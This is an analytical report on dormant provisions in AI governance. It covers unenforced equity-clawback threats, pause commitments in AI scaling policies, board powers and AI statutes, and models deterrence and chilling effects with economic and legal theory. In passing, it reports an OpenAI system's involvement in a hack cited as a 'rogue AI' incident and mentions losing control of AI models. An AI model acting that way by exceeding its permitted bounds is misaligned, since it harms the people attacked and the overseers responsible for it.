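# Dormant Provisions in AI Governance: Does an Unenforced Rule Still Change Behavior?

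## What a dormant provision is

A dormant provision is a rule in a contract, company policy, corporate charter or statute that is in effect but that nobody has applied. AI governance, meaning the laws, contracts and internal policies that shape how companies build and sell artificial intelligence, has many of them. One is the threat by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to cancel departing employees' equity. Another is the promise some AI companies made to pause training if their models grew dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Boards of directors seldom or never use their powers to stop a company, and the firms that sell access to AI models punish almost nobody for breaking the terms of use.

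It is hard to tell whether dormant provisions change anyone's behavior, because the enforcement record is empty both when a rule deters everyone and when it affects no one.

Some simple notation makes the difficulty plain. Suppose N people live under a rule, a share v of them break it, and the rule's owner acts on any given breach with probability q. The expected number of enforcement actions is N × v × q, which is zero whenever v or q is zero. The effect of the rule on conduct is another quantity, v₀ − v, where v₀ is the share who would have done the forbidden thing had the rule never existed. No enforcement record contains v₀. Take an invented company with 1,000 former employees and a contract term, never invoked, that forbids them to criticize it:

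| What happened | v₀ | v | q | Enforcement actions | Fall in criticism caused by the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The term frightened 200 would-be critics into silence | 20% | 0% | any value | 0 | 20 points |
| Nobody wanted to criticize the company | 0% | 0% | any value | 0 | none |
| 200 people criticized it and the company let it pass | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | none |

Counting breaches would identify the company that lets criticism pass, but it would not distinguish the frightened workforce from the contented one. Mixed cases are also likely. If 50 of the 200 people speak up and the company ignores them, the term has still silenced the other 150 without being enforced.

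Scholars of legislation faced this problem long before AI. The sociologist of law Griffiths observed that legal rules, when studied carefully, tend to have few of the effects their makers wanted, and that when a wanted effect does appear, it is often unclear whether the rule caused it. He found it just as puzzling that anyone expects a new law to do anything, since it is only ink on paper.

### Four kinds of dormancy

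Rules lie dormant for different reasons, and the reason affects what the people under them have to fear.

A never-triggered rule is one whose condition has not yet occurred. Until November 2026, one example was a capability threshold in the scaling policy of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A scaling policy is an AI company's published policy tying stronger safeguards to more capable models, and a capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy calls for more safeguards. This threshold was AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 10, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this finding on what it expected from future models, and that only a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model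 fell short. Whether a rule has been triggered may therefore be a matter of judgment, and the company bound by the rule may be the one that decides.

A rule is unenforced when its condition has occurred but the stated consequence has not followed. For example, a customer uses a model to write spam, in breach of the provider's terms, and keeps the account. Telling an unenforced rule apart from one that was never triggered requires reading the condition closely. California's AI safety law, SB 53, was in force when an OpenAI system was involved in a hack in 2026. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the incident fell outside the statute. The incident therefore did not trigger SB 53, though someone who looked only at the harm would count the law as unenforced.

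An unenforceable term is a contract term that a court would refuse to apply. A clause that bars an AI engineer in California from joining a rival is usually unenforceable, because state law voids most such clauses. The engineer may not know that, or may not want to pay a lawyer to prove it. Lawyers call a clause "in terrorem" if it works through the fear it causes, whether or not anyone would or could enforce it.

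Finally, a legislature may have enacted a rule that no authority enforces yet. The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024, but the requirements for "high-risk" AI systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Legislators had originally set earlier dates.

This last kind has two stages, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the large models that can serve many uses, have been through both. Between 2024 and August 2025, the duties on providers of these models were in the Act but did not apply. For the following year they applied, but the European Commission could not fine a provider for ignoring them. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global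 turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information three weeks later.

### Deterrence, chilling effect and decoration

In this report, a rule deters when it reduces conduct that it may properly target. It has a chilling effect when fear of it reduces lawful or valuable conduct. A decorative rule does not change the conduct it addresses, though it may change how people see its author.

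The term "chill" comes from American free speech law. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026), in *Chill*, found the word in 110 of the Supreme Court's 839 free speech cases, yet the Court has never settled on a test for when chilled speech amounts to a violation. Scholars have defined chill more precisely. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, traces the standard account to a 1978 article by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. In this account, fear of punishment leads people to censor themselves even though what they wanted to say or do was lawful or even desirable.

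On that account, chill is deterrence aimed at the wrong thing. The psychology is the same in both cases, and so is the visible result, inaction. Consider a former employee of an AI company who stays quiet for fear of a confidentiality clause. If the silence covers the design of an unreleased model, most people would call it deterrence and think the clause had worked as intended. If it covers a safety problem that the public has reason to know about, they would call it a chilling effect. Deciding which it is requires a judgment about what the company may properly forbid, which no measurement of how much the employee said can provide. People will disagree about that judgment. A company may sincerely regard public criticism by former staff as a breach of loyalty that it is entitled to prevent, while a legislator may regard the same criticism as the only warning the public will get.

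Training a large AI model is lawful, and the model may be very useful. If a company holds one back because its own policy promises a pause, the policy may have deterred something dangerous, or it may have deprived the public of a valuable model that would have been harmless. Nobody may know which at the time of the decision.

Penney thinks the standard account is too narrow and its empirical support weak. He argues that chilling effects mostly involve conformity: people who are unsure how to behave follow what they take to be the social norm, so they change what they say as well as saying less. This is a serious objection for dormant provisions because, if he is right, a rule could shape conduct even where nobody expects punishment. This report still includes fear in its definition of a chilling effect, because fear separates a chill from ordinary persuasion. But evidence that people went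 quiet does not by itself show that they were afraid.

*When Doesn't the Law Matter?*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on the blog Bet On It, lists several ways in which a law can fail to matter. People may know that nobody enforces it. They may not want to break it, as with a law against suicide, which most people have no wish to break. Or those who could enforce it may not want to, which is why laws against stealing from one's parents do so little. All of these have counterparts in AI. A rule that nobody wants to break is the easiest to mistake for a success, because a company that promises safety tests it would have run anyway will have a perfect record of compliance that the promise did nothing to cause.

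A rule that has no effect on its target can still cause harm in other ways. *Dealing with Dead Crimes* (Johnson, 2022) counts abuses by prosecutors among the harms of criminal statutes that have fallen out of use, since an official who wants a reason to charge someone can still use a forgotten offense.

### Who binds whom

An empty record also means different things depending on who made the rule, whom it binds and who would have to enforce it.

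In the simplest arrangement, a company sets rules for other people and enforces them itself. Its employees often hold vested equity, a stake in the company that they have already earned. At a fast-growing AI company this can be worth far more than a salary, so a threat to take it back matters to employees even if the company is unlikely to carry it out. Customers agree to acceptable-use terms, which limit what they may do with the company's model, for example by banning its use to build weapons. The company knows how often it has enforced these rules, but employees and customers mostly have to guess.

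A self-binding rule is one that its author must both obey and enforce. Scaling policies are an example, as are the pause commitments some of them have contained, which are promises to stop training or deployment if the required safeguards are not ready. Unlike an employee under contract, the author can rewrite the rule before it becomes burdensome. A record without violations may therefore mean that the author followed the rule or that it changed the rule in time, and one has to read the successive versions of the policy to find out which.

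A company's charter may instead give one body authority over another. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. At some AI companies, the board or a separate body of trustees also has a duty to a public mission alongside, or ahead of, the interests of investors. Executives who expect the board to object may drop a plan before it comes to a vote, so a board that has never blocked anything may be either powerful or inattentive.

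States bind companies from outside. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted oversight laws for the most capable models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under the Californian law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for instance when a company fails to publish its safety framework or report a critical incident, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. An outside enforcer does not bear the company's compliance costs and may win public credit for acting. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 15, 2026, accusing it of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, his office titled the announcement *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*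 (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that whether people lose control of an AI model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The phrase distinguishes rules that developers impose on themselves from rules that the state imposes on them.

### What would count as evidence

The enforcement record does not contain v₀, so the best source of evidence is a comparison with similar people or companies that are not under the rule. Researchers can create that group randomly in an experiment, but it may not exist outside the laboratory. Three American states now have laws on frontier AI, and the other 47 could in principle serve as the comparison. However, the same few developers sell in all 50 states, and anyone can read a safety framework published to satisfy California.

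Occasionally the comparison arises by accident, when a company does what a rule would have required without having the rule. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its makers intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei attributed the decision to a wish for "a higher standard of safety", not to any specific incident. The company had deleted its pause commitment nine months before. Had the commitment still been in place, many observers would have credited it with the delay, so a rule could easily get credit for a decision made on other grounds. The old commitment may still have mattered, since years of planning around it may have left habits behind.

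A second source of evidence is change over time, when whoever made a rule repeals it or announces that it will not be enforced. If former employees start to talk once a company renounces a threat against them, the threat was probably holding some of them back. But companies usually renounce threats during a scandal, which also gives people reasons to speak. If nobody starts to talk, the threat may never have mattered, or former employees may not believe the renunciation.

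For rules that have never been triggered or are not yet enforced, one can look for signs of preparation. The AI Act's duties, for example, applied for a year without fines. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, in its first requests, assumed providers had used that year to draft their documentation, appoint a representative and either sign the EU's code of practice or comply in another way. This assumption doesn't prove that companies prepared, though their answers could supply some evidence. Nor does a deadline guarantee preparation. The European standards bodies responsible for the technical standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines of April and August 2025, and their lateness became one of the reasons for postponing the rules.

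Preparation under a self-binding rule is even harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method was meant to match all the outside participants in its "bug bounty", which pays people for discovering such flaws. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had finished on October 6, almost three months early. The public date may well have sped up the work. But the company chose a goal that it was moderately confident of reaching and had its own commercial reasons to want, so we cannot tell from early completion alone how much publishing the goal contributed.

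The remaining evidence is the testimony of the people under the rule, who know best why they kept quiet or held back. American courts have been wary of it. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), where the plaintiffs objected to the army's surveillance of lawful political groups, the Supreme Court held that "allegations of a subjective 'chill'" could not stand in for a concrete harm. It repeated the point in 2013 against lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky object that this overlooks the injury, which was the conversations that never took place. The more awkward problem for researchers is that testimony will tend to reveal chilling effects and miss deterrence, even where a rule produces plenty of both. Someone whom a rule stopped from reporting a danger has good reason to say so later, and may overstate it, while someone it stopped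 from stealing a model's code will not volunteer for an interview.

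## Why an unenforced rule might still work: the theory

A dormant provision can keep people quiet even if they think enforcement is unlikely, as long as they stand to lose enough. Economists usually trace this reasoning to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which treats crime like any other choice. A person commits an offense if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Becker saw no need for a special psychology of criminals because he thought they differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives.

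### Expected cost

Consider a former employee of an AI company who is thinking of criticizing it in public, in breach of a term that lets the company cancel her equity. Let B be the dollar value she puts on speaking and L what she would lose if the company enforced the term. From here on, q stands for her subjective enforcement probability, meaning how likely she thinks enforcement is, which may be far from the company's true rate. If she is risk-neutral, so that only the average outcome matters to her, she stays silent when

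qL > B

Suppose her equity is worth $1.5 million and speaking is worth $20,000 to her. She will stay silent if q is above 20,000/1,500,000, or about 1.33 percent. The term can also come to deter her more even if its wording stays the same. If the company's valuation triples, so does L, and the threshold falls to 0.44 percent.

Suppose she and her former colleagues start out believing that the company punishes one critic in 20, about as firmly as if they had watched 20 cases and seen one punishment. This belief can be written as a Beta(1,19) distribution, whose mean gives her q, initially 5 percent. After n people have spoken unpunished, q falls to 1/(20 + n). It reaches exactly 1/75 at n = 55, and she will speak only when it is below that, after 56 others have spoken unpunished.

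If all of them value speaking at $20,000, nobody speaks first. They never learn whether the company would enforce the term, so their belief about enforcement survives even if the company never meant to enforce it. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Everyone's belief fits what they have seen, because nobody does the thing that would test it.

People differ, of course, and some have stronger reasons to speak:

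| Critics who have spoken unpunished | Believed chance of enforcement | Value of speaking above which a person speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | $75,000 |
| 10 | 3.3% | $50,000 |
| 30 | 2.0% | $30,000 |
| 56 | 1.3% | $19,737 |

A few determined critics could therefore lead the rest to speak, since each makes speaking look safer to someone slightly less determined. But the early critics take the risk, mostly to the benefit of those who speak later. One act of enforcement would also undo much of the reassurance. If the company punished the 57th critic, the believed chance of punishment would rise to 2/77, or 2.6 percent, and another 74 people would have to speak unpunished before it fell below 1/75 again.

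This arithmetic assumes that everyone sees every case and that the cases are alike. But a company may ignore a complaint about the cafeteria and still punish someone who reveals a safety failure, so 56 mild critics going unpunished may be weak evidence of what would happen to a serious one.

Attitudes to risk also matter. Becker cited studies of seven felonies across American states, in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offenses more than the severity of punishment did. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. If former employees were similar, a remote chance of a huge loss would deter them less than it would deter a risk-neutral person. But someone whose savings are mostly in one company's shares is more likely to be cautious. Suppose a person has $2 million, $1.5 million of it in equity, and logarithmic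 utility, a common assumption under which an extra dollar matters less the richer one is. That person would stay silent at any q above about 0.73 percent, little more than half the risk-neutral threshold.

Becker's model also explains why an owner might want a rule it hardly ever enforces. Police and courts cost money. If offenders are risk-neutral, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment saves on enforcement without changing the number of offenses, so the cheapest policy combines a tiny probability with an enormous penalty. Becker saw a similar tendency in English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which seldom convicted offenders but punished them severely. A contract term is even cheaper, because drafting it costs almost nothing. The probability must stay above zero, however, because people who are certain that q is zero won't stay silent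 however large L is.

### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat, unlike a promise, has to be carried out only when it fails. If a company frightens every former employee into silence by threatening to cancel their equity, it never has to cancel any. Many cancellations would suggest that the threat was not working very well.

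Once somebody has publicly criticized the company despite the term, enforcing it will not withdraw the criticism. Suppose that canceling the critic's $1.5 million in equity would cost the company $10 million in legal fees, bad publicity and lost recruits. A company that cared only about this one case would let the matter drop. An employee who knew those figures could predict this and conclude that speaking was safe. Game theorists say that such a threat is not credible.

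The threat can still work if she is unsure of the figures or the people. Perhaps the chief executive is vindictive, or the legal department applies the contract without asking anyone. If she puts the chance of something like this at 2 percent, which is above the threshold of 1/75 (about 1.3 percent), she stays silent. So when carrying out a threat would hurt the issuer, the threat works only if the target doubts that the issuer would hold back.

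The company may have reason to encourage that doubt. It deals with many employees over many years, so a punishment that makes no sense in one case may be worthwhile if it keeps the others quiet. In 1982 the game theorists David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed how even a slight suspicion that a firm is irrationally tough can lead an ordinary firm to act tough to maintain that suspicion. This makes early critics the most likely targets. A company that doesn't plan to enforce a term also has a reason never to say so, since it loses nothing by leaving the matter ambiguous.

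A company can also make its threat more credible by giving up the choice of whether to carry it out. If equity lapses automatically unless the departing employee signs an agreement, nobody at the company has to decide to take it, so the employee cannot count on managers' reluctance. A veto may also shape corporate bargaining without anyone using it, provided the other side thinks its holder would use it.

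### Promises to oneself

Self-binding rules, such as pause commitments, face a different obstacle, which economists call time inconsistency. The best plan to announce today may not be the best one to follow later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in 1977. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and says it will not pay for dams to protect them. Once people have built there anyway, the government would rather build the dams, and the builders know this in advance.

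An AI company that promises to pause at some threshold wins trust from staff, customers and legislators right away. When it reaches the threshold, it already has that trust and faces only the losses from pausing. The damage from breaking the promise might still hold it to its word. That damage grows as other people come to rely on the promise, for example when researchers take jobs at the company because of it, or when a legislature holds off on a law. If the company broke its promise, those people would feel cheated, and some could retaliate.

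But the company can also change the promise. It will pause only if pausing costs less than both openly breaking the promise and amending it first. Suppose a pause would cost $2 billion, an open breach $3 billion, and an amendment with a reasoned explanation $500 million. The company would pause if its only alternative were an open breach, but since it can amend the promise, it will do that instead. Concern for its reputation may therefore keep a company from openly breaking its promise without making it pause.

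Amending a rule probably hurts a company's reputation more as the trigger nears, because rewriting it the week before it would apply looks evasive. So we should expect a company that foresees trouble to amend early, when few people are paying attention and it can plausibly cite other reasons. The timing of Anthropic's deletion of its pause commitment fits this prediction and an honest change of mind equally well. A company that also judges whether it has reached the threshold can instead avoid triggering the rule by interpreting the evidence in its own favor.

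The promise still has value despite these escape routes. A company that thinks it might be held to a pause has a reason to finish its safeguards before it reaches the threshold, so that it never has to choose whether to pause. Even a modest chance of being bound could speed up that work. The promise's designers can also make escape harder by requiring long notice before any amendment, or the consent of someone outside the company. A law that turned the promise into a legal duty would go further, because the company could not amend it alone.

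### Fear of a mistaken court

The standard account of chilling effects rests on the same expected-cost reasoning. According to Penney, Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, treated the chilling effect as a branch of decision theory and attributed it to the uncertainty of the legal process. Because courts make mistakes, even people who know their conduct is lawful must, if they are rational, allow for the chance that a judge will find otherwise and for the expense of proving the point, especially when the rule is vague.

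The former employee's case shows how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose the term is unenforceable and contesting it would cost her $150,000 whether she wins or loses. If she were sure of winning, L would be the legal bill alone and the threshold would rise to 13.3 percent. She would speak, because her estimate of q is still 5 percent. But if she sees a chance x that the court would wrongly uphold the term, L becomes $150,000 + x × $1.5 million, and she stays silent once x exceeds one in six. A lawyer's advice that she would "probably" win is not enough for her to decide, because her chance of losing could still be higher than that.

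Speech is also unusual because its benefits often go mostly to people other than the speaker. B includes only what speaking is worth to her. If her warning would save the public $100 million, almost none of that counts toward B, so the threat silences her as easily as it would silence someone with a petty grievance. A thief who sells a company's secrets, by contrast, keeps the gain and leaves others with the loss. This difference is a good reason to tolerate more dormant threats against theft than against criticism.

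Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in his dissent in *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974) that a threat can change behavior without being carried out. The U.S. Supreme Court had upheld a statute that let the government dismiss federal employees for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". The dismissed employee in the case had accused his regional director of misconduct. Marshall compared the standard to the sword of Damocles, which hung over a courtier's head by a single horsehair. The value of such a sword, he wrote, "is that it hangs—not that it drops". He thought that for every employee who tested the limits, many more would choose caution and say nothing.

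The majority had answered that the standard did not cover constitutionally protected speech. Marshall found this inadequate because employees still had to guess which speech was protected. In the terms used above, a general assurance that a rule excludes lawful conduct barely lowers x for someone who does not know what is lawful. Marshall was predicting behavior, though, and had no count of the employees who had kept quiet.

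Penney doubts this line of thought partly because of evidence from criminology that people often do not know the law, seldom weigh costs and benefits as the model requires, and respond only weakly, if detectably at all, to legal penalties. Few people may multiply a tiny q by a huge L. The objection is weaker for a contract term than for an obscure statute, because someone who has just signed an agreement with $1.5 million at stake has a strong reason to read it.

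Penney also points to chilling effects where no legal penalty seems to exist. He examined monthly views of 47 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views dropped by about a quarter that month. They had been growing by about 41,000 a month and then shrank by about 68,000 a month, while comparison groups of articles on other subjects showed no similar change. Reading Wikipedia is legal, and Penney found no reports of arrests for it, so he concludes that Schauer's theory cannot explain the drop.

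That conclusion goes a little too far. Readers could have feared that an agency would put them on a watch list, a small risk of serious harm even if no statute provides for it. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing was only two months earlier. But the study makes it plausible that people stop doing lawful things without any particular punishment in mind.

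### Influence without punishment

A rule can also influence people who expect no penalty. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, distinguished law's function of "making statements" from its direct control of behavior, and thought this function made most sense as a way to change social norms. But he argued that legislators should not enact a legal statement that has bad consequences, however noble it sounds.

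Cooter's *Expressive Law and Economics* describes two ways this could happen. One is tipping. For example, 100 engineers at an AI company might each be willing to raise safety concerns before a product launch only if most of the others did. Silence and candor would then both be stable. A written duty to raise concerns could lead each engineer to expect the others to speak up, and so move the group from silence to candor without changing anyone's values or punishing anyone.

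The other way does change values. Economists usually treat a sanction as a price, an external constraint, but people may also adopt an obligation as their own. Breaking it then carries a psychological penalty, which Cooter regards as part of what it means to internalize a norm. If M is the dollar equivalent of that penalty, the former employee stays silent when

qL + M > B

For someone who feels that she gave her word when she signed, M might exceed $20,000. She would then keep quiet even if q were zero. Even if the company promised not to enforce the term, she might still feel bound unless she also took the promise as permission to speak.

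The legal scholar Richard McAdams has emphasized that a rule can work without enforcement by helping people coordinate. When two drivers approach a crossing, each would rather give way than crash. A yield sign facing one of them settles who goes first, even if no police enforce it, because each driver expects the other to follow it. The sign works as a focal point, a solution that stands out when people need to agree on one. Two AI companies might similarly use a published threshold to settle when both should slow down.

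Whether that works depends on what the companies want. If each would rather pause provided the other does, a threshold can solve their problem by marking when to pause. If each would rather press ahead whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, a threshold gives neither a reason to stop. Disagreements about whether voluntary AI commitments can restrain a race are often about which of these situations the companies are in.

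Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, argues that people seldom respond to the law as isolated individuals and that their response depends on the groups they are committed to. By the same reasoning, a confidentiality rule may make staff who identify with the company more discreet but provoke a former employee whose friends criticize the company. An average across both could show no effect even though the rule had affected each of them.

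Inside a company, a rule may work simply because people plan around it. If a policy requires stronger security once a model reaches a certain level, managers have to estimate when that will happen, request a budget, and make someone responsible for the work. An engineer who wants a month for testing can point to the policy instead of arguing the case from scratch, and a colleague who wants to skip the testing has to explain why. This can happen without a penalty, as long as the policy governs the work of people at the company.

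### The case for decoration

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, doubted that formal policies usually govern how work is done. They argued that organizations adopt offices, programs and procedures largely because society sees these as signs of a properly run organization. Adopting them brings legitimacy, money and better odds of survival, whether or not they improve the work. A university that hires a Nobel laureate may attract grants and students even if it gets less teaching for its money.

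But such structures often get in the way of the work. Organizations respond by keeping the formal structure while letting daily activity diverge from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers leave goals vague, delegate the details to professionals and make inspection ceremonial. They also avoid collecting awkward data, as when hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders help by overlooking anomalies and assuming everyone is acting in good faith.

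Decoupling can happen without conspiracy or cynicism. The staff who write a safety policy may sincerely believe in it and never learn how little it affects the training schedule. Meyer and Rowan thought that an organization would undermine its own legitimacy if it openly admitted the gap between its policy and its practice.

They expected the gap to be widest where outsiders cannot easily judge what an organization produces. Where customers can inspect the product, success depends on efficiency, and managers watch the work closely. An AI company's customers can find out in an afternoon whether its model writes good code, but almost nobody outside the company can tell how much its safety policy has reduced the chance of a disaster. So we should expect tight control over the product and more ceremony around safety.

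It also doesn't mean much that many companies adopt similar policies. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum describes how a practice becomes more established as more organizations conform to it, which makes organizations more alike. Ten scaling policies with the same headings could come from ten companies solving the same problem, or from nine copying the first.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied this kind of analysis to law. American civil rights statutes banned discrimination by employers but did not make clear what counted as compliance. From the 1960s onward, many employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which were easy to show to outsiders. Edelman called such structures symbolic, and argued in later work that judges came to accept their existence as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at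 whether they worked. Symbolic compliance can thus change the meaning of the law. The same could happen to an AI statute that requires a "reasonable" safety framework, if courts and regulators judged what is reasonable by what companies had already published.

Yet Edelman thought some of the offices were more than symbolic. Their staff help define what compliance means inside the organization, and some take the job seriously. A safety team hired for appearances may gain allies and a budget, and in time become hard to overrule.

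The theory's weakness is that it can explain nearly any policy after the fact, since a researcher can interpret both vague and detailed policies as ceremonial. To test it, a researcher has to compare daily work before and after the policy, but a decoupled organization would prefer not to gather that information. Even a rule that changes nothing inside the company may change what others do. For example, legislators who find a voluntary policy reassuring may postpone a binding one.

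### What each theory predicts

These theories are easier to tell apart when a rule is repealed than when it is adopted, because most of them predict some visible response to adoption. If people complied out of fear, their behavior should change once they believe the penalty is gone. If they complied out of habit or an internalized norm, it should change slowly. Repealing a decorative rule should change nothing. A visible failure to enforce a rule also helps, but the results are harder to interpret. When a critic goes unpunished, others may speak because the risk looks smaller or because speaking now looks normal, and only the first reason concerns enforcement. Experimenters can separate the two by telling people that a term is void without showing them anyone who has broken it.

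In the table, "near the trigger" means just before a rule's condition is met. For a rule on employees, that is when someone is close to breaking it.

| Theory | On adoption | Near the trigger | After a visible failure to enforce | On repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Breaches fall, most among people with much to lose | People hold back if qL exceeds B | Breaches rise as people lower their estimate of q | Breaches rise quickly if people believe the repeal |
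| Credible threats | Breaches fall only if people doubt that the owner would hold back | The owner warns, bargains or makes an early example | The threat collapses if people learn what enforcement would cost the owner | Little changes if people had already stopped believing the threat |
| Self-binding under time inconsistency | The author gains trust at little immediate cost | The author finishes its safeguards, amends the rule or disputes that the condition has occurred | Trust falls and the author's later promises carry less weight | Conduct changes only if the rule would have cost more to break than to keep |
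| Schauer's chilling effect | Lawful conduct falls too, especially under vague wording | People avoid anything close to the line | Lawful conduct recovers partly, since the next case may differ | Lawful conduct recovers if the repeal is clear and covers past agreements |
| Expression and focal points | Conduct shifts if people expect others to comply | Compliance holds while others comply | Little changes unless breaches become common knowledge | The norm may outlast the rule, or people may read the repeal as permission |
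| Planning target | Managers assign staff, money and dates | Preparation speeds up | Little changes while managers keep the target | Routines persist, then fade as budgets move |
| Decoration | The owner's reputation improves and the work stays the same | The owner relies on vague terms and exceptions | The owner explains the failure and the work stays the same | The owner's reputation may suffer and the work stays the same |

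## How courts and regulators treat clauses that are never invoked

Judges disagreed about threats that nobody carries out long before AI companies existed, and many of the early cases concerned wills. A no-contest clause cancels the gift of any heir who challenges the will in court. Lawyers also call it an in terrorem clause, a term English judges first used dismissively. When a will threatened to cancel a gift of money or goods but did not say who would receive it instead, the judges concluded that the person making the will had only wanted to frighten the heir, and they let the heir keep the gift even after a challenge. They enforced the threat if the will named a substitute.

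Most American courts now enforce no-contest clauses at least some of the time. A parent can usually leave an adult child nothing, so judges see little wrong with an inheritance that depends on the child not suing. They also want to spare families the cost and embarrassment of a trial.

Suppose a will leaves a daughter $200,000, she would inherit $1 million if the will were invalid, and a challenge would cost her $50,000 in legal fees. Without a no-contest clause, she risks only the fees, so on average she gains by suing if her chance of winning is above 6.25 percent. With the clause, she also risks losing the $200,000, and the threshold rises to 25 percent. The clause would have no effect if the will left her nothing, so lawyers advise clients to leave a likely challenger enough to make her hesitate.

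Someone who bullies a dying man into changing his will can also have a no-contest clause added to discourage challenges. Many states therefore refuse to enforce the clause against a challenger who had probable cause. In California, a challenger had probable cause if the facts she knew when she sued would have led a reasonable person to think she was reasonably likely to win. New York protects such a challenger only in a few situations, such as when she alleges forgery. Florida doesn't enforce these clauses at all.

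The probable-cause exception is meant to deter spiteful lawsuits without discouraging honest ones. It works well for a daughter with strong evidence, who can expect to keep her $200,000 even if she loses. A daughter with a 15 percent chance of winning may still decide not to sue, because she can't be sure a judge would find her reasons good enough.

### From wills to noncompetes

In 1960 the law professor Harlan Blake applied the same idea to noncompetes, which are promises by employees not to work for a rival after they leave. He wrote that for every noncompete that reaches a court, thousands have "an in terrorem effect" on employees and on the companies that might hire them (quoted in the American Constitution Society's *No Exit*, 2019). *Fifty Ways to Leave Your Employer* (Bishara, 2011) calls Blake's article, *Employee Agreements Not to Compete*, the authoritative review of the history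 of noncompetes.

Blake did not base his figure of "thousands" on a count, but he was right to include rival companies. A rival that fears a lawsuit may refuse to hire someone who would have ignored her noncompete. Blake also mentioned rivals that wanted to stay on good terms with the former employer. In either case, the employee's beliefs about the law make no difference.

Most states enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in length and geographic reach. Bishara notes that courts judge this case by case, so an employee often can't tell whether her noncompete would hold up. Unlike a no-contest clause, which a court would usually enforce, a noncompete may keep people in their jobs even if a court would refuse to enforce it.

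### Why void terms survive

Sullivan (2009), in *The Puzzling Persistence of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, asks why a company with good lawyers would insist on a term that no court will enforce as written. Some companies make mistakes or copy old forms. Others hope the law will change, or think a small chance of enforcement is worth the gamble. A company may also rely on the other side's sense of honor to keep the promise. But Sullivan thinks the most obvious reason is that the other side doesn't know the term is void or won't spend the money to prove it. California has refused to enforce noncompetes against employees since 1872, but employers there have kept asking people to sign them.

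Kuklin (1988), in *On the Knowing Inclusion of Unenforceable Contract and Lease Terms*, described the same temptation. A landlord who includes an unenforceable term may win a dispute without a fight if the tenant never learns her rights, and loses almost nothing if she does, because she can only use the rights she already had. Kuklin admitted that tenants' faith in such terms was hard to document, and that some tenants might be too cynical to believe anything a landlord wrote.

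Courts make the temptation stronger when they repair bad terms. According to the American Constitution Society, judges in most states may rewrite an excessive noncompete or strike out the offending words, and Nevada requires them to revise it. Suppose a state allows noncompetes of one year, and a company writes three years into its contracts:

| What the company writes and what the court does | An employee who believes the clause stays away for | An employee who challenges it stays away for |
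|---|---|---|
| One year, which the court enforces | 1 year | 1 year |
| Three years, which the court trims to one | 3 years | 1 year |
| Three years, which the court strikes out entirely | 3 years | 0 years |

If courts trim an overbroad clause, the company ends up no worse off than if it had written an honest one, apart from legal fees. Sullivan argues that judges who do this are trying to be fair to the two parties in front of them but forget the other employees who signed the same form. He wants courts to consider those employees too, and to treat such clauses more harshly.

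Striking out the whole clause would give the company something to lose, but probably not enough to deter it. In the example, the company gains two extra years from each employee who believes the clause and loses one year from each who challenges it. If one employee in 100 goes to court, the company gains 198 years and loses one. It would lose more than it gained only if more than two-thirds of its employees sued, or if news of one victory reached the rest. Where the law allows no noncompetes, as in California, striking out the clause takes away nothing the company was entitled to.

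A company can also avoid a ruling by promising not to enforce a clause against one worker, while keeping it in other workers' contracts. A former employee of the sandwich chain Jimmy John's asked a court to declare his and his coworkers' noncompetes unenforceable. The company swore that it would not enforce his, and the court dismissed the claim. The American Constitution Society reports that Trunk Club, a clothing service owned by Nordstrom, did much the same after threatening to sue a personal shopper who wanted to work for a children's boutique.

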